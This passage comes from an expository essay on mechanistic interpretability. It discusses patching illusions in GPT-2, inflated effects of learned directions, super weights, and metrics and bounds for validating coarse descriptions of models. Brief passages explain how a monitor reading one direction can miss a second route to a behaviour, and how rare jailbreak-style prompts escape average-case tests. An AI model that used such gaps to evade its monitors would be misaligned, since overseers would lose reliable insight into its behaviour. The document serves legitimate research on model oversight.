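Patching can make the first two units look like the mechanism. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and on 5, which gives hidden states (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5), then copies only the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second run into the first. The patched state is (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in unit 1 to activate unit 2, which the network never does by itself, but the result makes the direction seem to represent the input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability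 illusion.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where the task was to complete the sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. Here, the patch was meant to make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much of the model's margin for the correct name each patch removed. At 100%, the model no longer prefers either name on average, and above that it prefers the wrong one.

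| Place of the patch | Everything patched | Learned direction | Active part of the learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, which fits earlier evidence that this layer plays little part in the task. Yet patching one direction within the layer removed almost half the margin. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. That part cannot affect the output directly, so it must have done what unit 1 does in the tiny network. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Leaving out the comparable part of the direction in the residual stream made little difference,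 and Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as genuine.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The tiny network gives the first objection some support because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, one can rotate the coordinates of its hidden layer so that the supposedly illusory direction takes over the role of unit 3. Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the boundaries between components are meaningful. If they are, the result for MLP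 layer 8 is hard to accept as a description of what the model normally does.

The table also shows that a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain this in *Whose Effect Is It?* by proving that if a change in activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

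In the tiny network, this sum is exact. Replacing the whole hidden state moves the output from 3 to 5, an effect of +2. The illusory direction contributes +2, unit 3 contributes +2, and the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, contributes −2. The best single direction would move the output by about 4.2, to about 7.2, well past the 5 that the other input produces. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour such a direction whether or not the network uses it.

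Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed this in language models. In a film-review task, a direction trained to make the desired word more probable moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They found the same pattern just before the output in 14 models. Inside the networks, directions trained with the original objective had effects even at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

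These results support Wu and colleagues' view that training can create misleading effects, and Makelov and colleagues' warning that a successful patch is weak evidence of a mechanism. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with that of the whole state. This exposes exaggerated effects, but it would miss some illusions, such as the one in the tiny network, where the illusory direction and the whole state both have an effect of exactly +2.

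When steering along a direction makes a model more misaligned than fine-tuning did, the larger effect is not extra evidence that the fine-tuned model relied on that direction.

### Several routes to the same behaviour

A direction may help cause a behaviour on some inputs but not on others. Suppose a model answers in French either because the user writes in French or because the developer's instructions require it. Let a and b measure these two influences, with the model answering in French when either exceeds 2. It answers in French in the state (3, 0) because of a and in (0, 3) because of b, but does not answer in French in (0, 0).

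A monitor that reads only *a* gives the last two states the same score, so it doesn't meet the condition for a sufficient summary. It would still score perfectly on test data in which only users ask for French. Projecting out *a* also wouldn't prevent French answers to the second kind of prompt. Refusal seems to be this type of behaviour, since researchers have found several directions that influence it.

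Two numbers would solve the problem in this example, but only if the researcher knows about the second influence. A high score on one dataset cannot show that it exists, which is another reason to test probes under changed conditions.

### Rare inputs and single weights

*Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay on how to study language models, recommends looking for simple collective laws, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature. A commenter objects that alignment failures are often narrow exploits or unusual correlations, rather than one quantity drifting past a threshold. The commenter argues that if a one-sentence rhyme can break a model's safeguards, a single variable averaged over millions of parameters will by construction miss the failure.

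Researchers who judge a collective description by its average error can miss rare but large failures. Suppose a description predicts behaviour exactly on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts and is wrong by 1 on the last. Its average error is only 0.0001. A researcher would need about 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding such a prompt, but a user looking for an exploit may find one much sooner.

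However, a collective variable can be measured on each input instead of averaged over many. A direction gives a new value for every token and can respond strongly to a rare prompt, as the Assistant Axis does to some jailbreaks. The description can still fail if the prompt changes the behaviour through coordinates that the direction does not measure. In reply, the essay says that detailed features and circuits are useful too, and presents the search for general laws as a complement to them.

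The detail that a collective description ignores can also be as small as one weight. In 2024 Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters destroyed its ability to produce meaningful text. They called such weights "super weights". Someone who tested the model's robustness by removing a random 1% of its weights would miss this one 99 times out of 100, and might conclude that no single weight matters.

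Removing a super weight makes abilities disappear even though the weight does not contain them. A description in terms of modes may therefore be accurate for the intact model but fail to predict the effects of compressing or editing it, because those operations change weights that the description leaves out. To predict those effects, researchers need to know which components the modes depend on, as well as how strongly each mode is active.

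### Which tests recognise a correct description?

Nobody knows the correct high-level description of a language model, so it is hard to tell whether a test of such descriptions works. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, therefore turned to ten simulated systems for which researchers agree on the answer:

| Detailed system | Correct coarse description |
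|---|---|
| Gas particles | Gas laws |
| Individual predators and prey | Equations for the two populations |
| Moving particles, or vibrations in a lattice | Heat equation, in one and two dimensions |
| Simulated magnet | Ising model, in which neighbouring atoms interact |
| Network of genes with several activity levels | Rule with only "on" and "off" |
| Single wires of a logic circuit | Gates that process several bits |
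| Voltages in a transistor circuit | Network of logic gates |
| Transistors of the MOS 6502 processor | Its logic gates or its instruction set |
| Transformer compiled from a sorting program | The program |

For each system, they also made incorrect versions of the coarse description by changing the model, its mapping to the detailed system or the conditions where it applies. They then tested more than thirty metrics in four families. Observational metrics compare outputs, functional metrics compare how outputs respond to inputs, and informational metrics include probing accuracy. Causal metrics measure whether the coarse description predicts the result of changing something inside the detailed system.

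Only causal metrics reliably separated correct from incorrect descriptions, and only some of them did. Méloux and colleagues designed six further experiments in which the error did not show up in ordinary data or appeared only under particular interventions. No metric from the other three families detected these errors consistently. Interchange intervention accuracy, a common score for directions found by DAS, detected two of the six. It measures how often a patch produces the output the coarse description predicts, so it can miss errors in the steps before the output.

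Their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. One version works as follows:

1. Choose random values for some of the coarse variables.
2. Choose a detailed state that has these values.
3. Run both models, summarise the detailed result and measure how far it is from the coarse prediction.
4. In some of the runs, also scramble the detailed variables that the description treats as irrelevant.
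5. Average the errors.

The comparison in step 3 resembles the closure defect, except that CAE uses an average instead of the worst case. The scrambling in step 4 checks whether the ignored details can be ignored. Without it, CAE failed two of the six experiments. In one of them, a hidden variable influenced both cause and effect, and the error score stayed near 0 without scrambling but was close to 1 with it.

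About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the incorrect descriptions, but rare errors took more. In the compiled transformer, which computes the rank of each number in a list, one false description was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In random lists of 15 numbers, this happens one time in 15. The number of tests needed for a 95% chance of detecting the error grew in proportion to the length of the list, at about 2.5 tests per item. The number depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network, so common errors should take few tests to find even in a large network. But an error that occurs once in a million cases would take millions of random interventions to find.

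The benchmark is good evidence that neither matching outputs nor a successful probe can validate a description. The evidence for the scrambling step is narrower. It comes mainly from the six constructed experiments and two other systems, the gene network and the logic circuit, because only those two have ignored variables to scramble. Scrambling can also create states that never occur in practice. In one experiment, this raised the error of the correct description and made the incorrect one harder to spot. In a language model, random changes might activate dormant pathways like the one in Makelov and colleagues' example.

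The systems also differ from a trained language model. The only transformer among them came from a compiler, which makes its internal variables far easier to identify. CAE requires a complete coarse model and a rule that links it to the details, but most claims about modes consist of only a direction and a label. CAE also does not rule out contrived descriptions that are complicated enough to pass, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

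### Bounding what a description leaves out

Researchers could try to prove that the details a collective description ignores have little effect, instead of testing them one sample at a time. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with ideas from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to relate descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail.

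A physicist might replace each small block of atoms in a magnet with a single average, adjust the strengths of the interactions so that the large-scale predictions stay correct, and repeat this with larger blocks. Physicists call interactions that weaken with every round "irrelevant" and those that strengthen "relevant". An interaction that halves each round falls to about a thousandth of its original strength after ten rounds.

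Greenspan and colleagues want to achieve what they call separation of scales, which means that when the relevant variables are fixed, changing the irrelevant ones alters a chosen behaviour by at most a stated amount ε. In the earlier example with x times y, this is easy to prove if the difference d never exceeds 0.2, because ignoring d then changes the behaviour by at most 0.01. The proof doesn't apply if d can exceed that limit. For a language model, researchers would have to show that no prompt can push the ignored variables beyond their assumed range.

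An ideal method would take a set of features, a level of detail, a behaviour and an acceptable error for that behaviour. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their influence on the behaviour, and a bound on the influence of everything else. Current tools provide no such bound. A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary may split a latent for scientists into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, but it does not show how much a user loses by keeping only the general one.

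Greenspan and colleagues propose two projects. The first is a toy model of renormalisation, probably with artificial data whose hierarchy of features is known, to study how networks combine fine features into coarse ones. The second is a general tool for extracting features from real models at an adjustable level of detail. Researchers could test a proposed separation of relevant from irrelevant directions by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant ones and measuring whether the behaviour changes by more than the permitted error.

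This research agenda has not produced a demonstrated guarantee for a language model. In physics, distance or energy provides a natural scale, but researchers still have to find one for neural networks, and there may be several. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous results in toy models and under restricted conditions. They accept that the guarantees may weaken in realistic settings, or that the tool may need too much compute to run on the largest models. They also warn about "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink as the description becomes coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour.

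Greenspan and colleagues describe a bound on every possible change as the ideal, but the bound they consider reasonably achievable is probabilistic. A probabilistic bound could show that ignored details seldom matter for ordinary users, but it would allow rare exceptions. Developers would need the stricter bound to protect against someone who searches for those exceptions.
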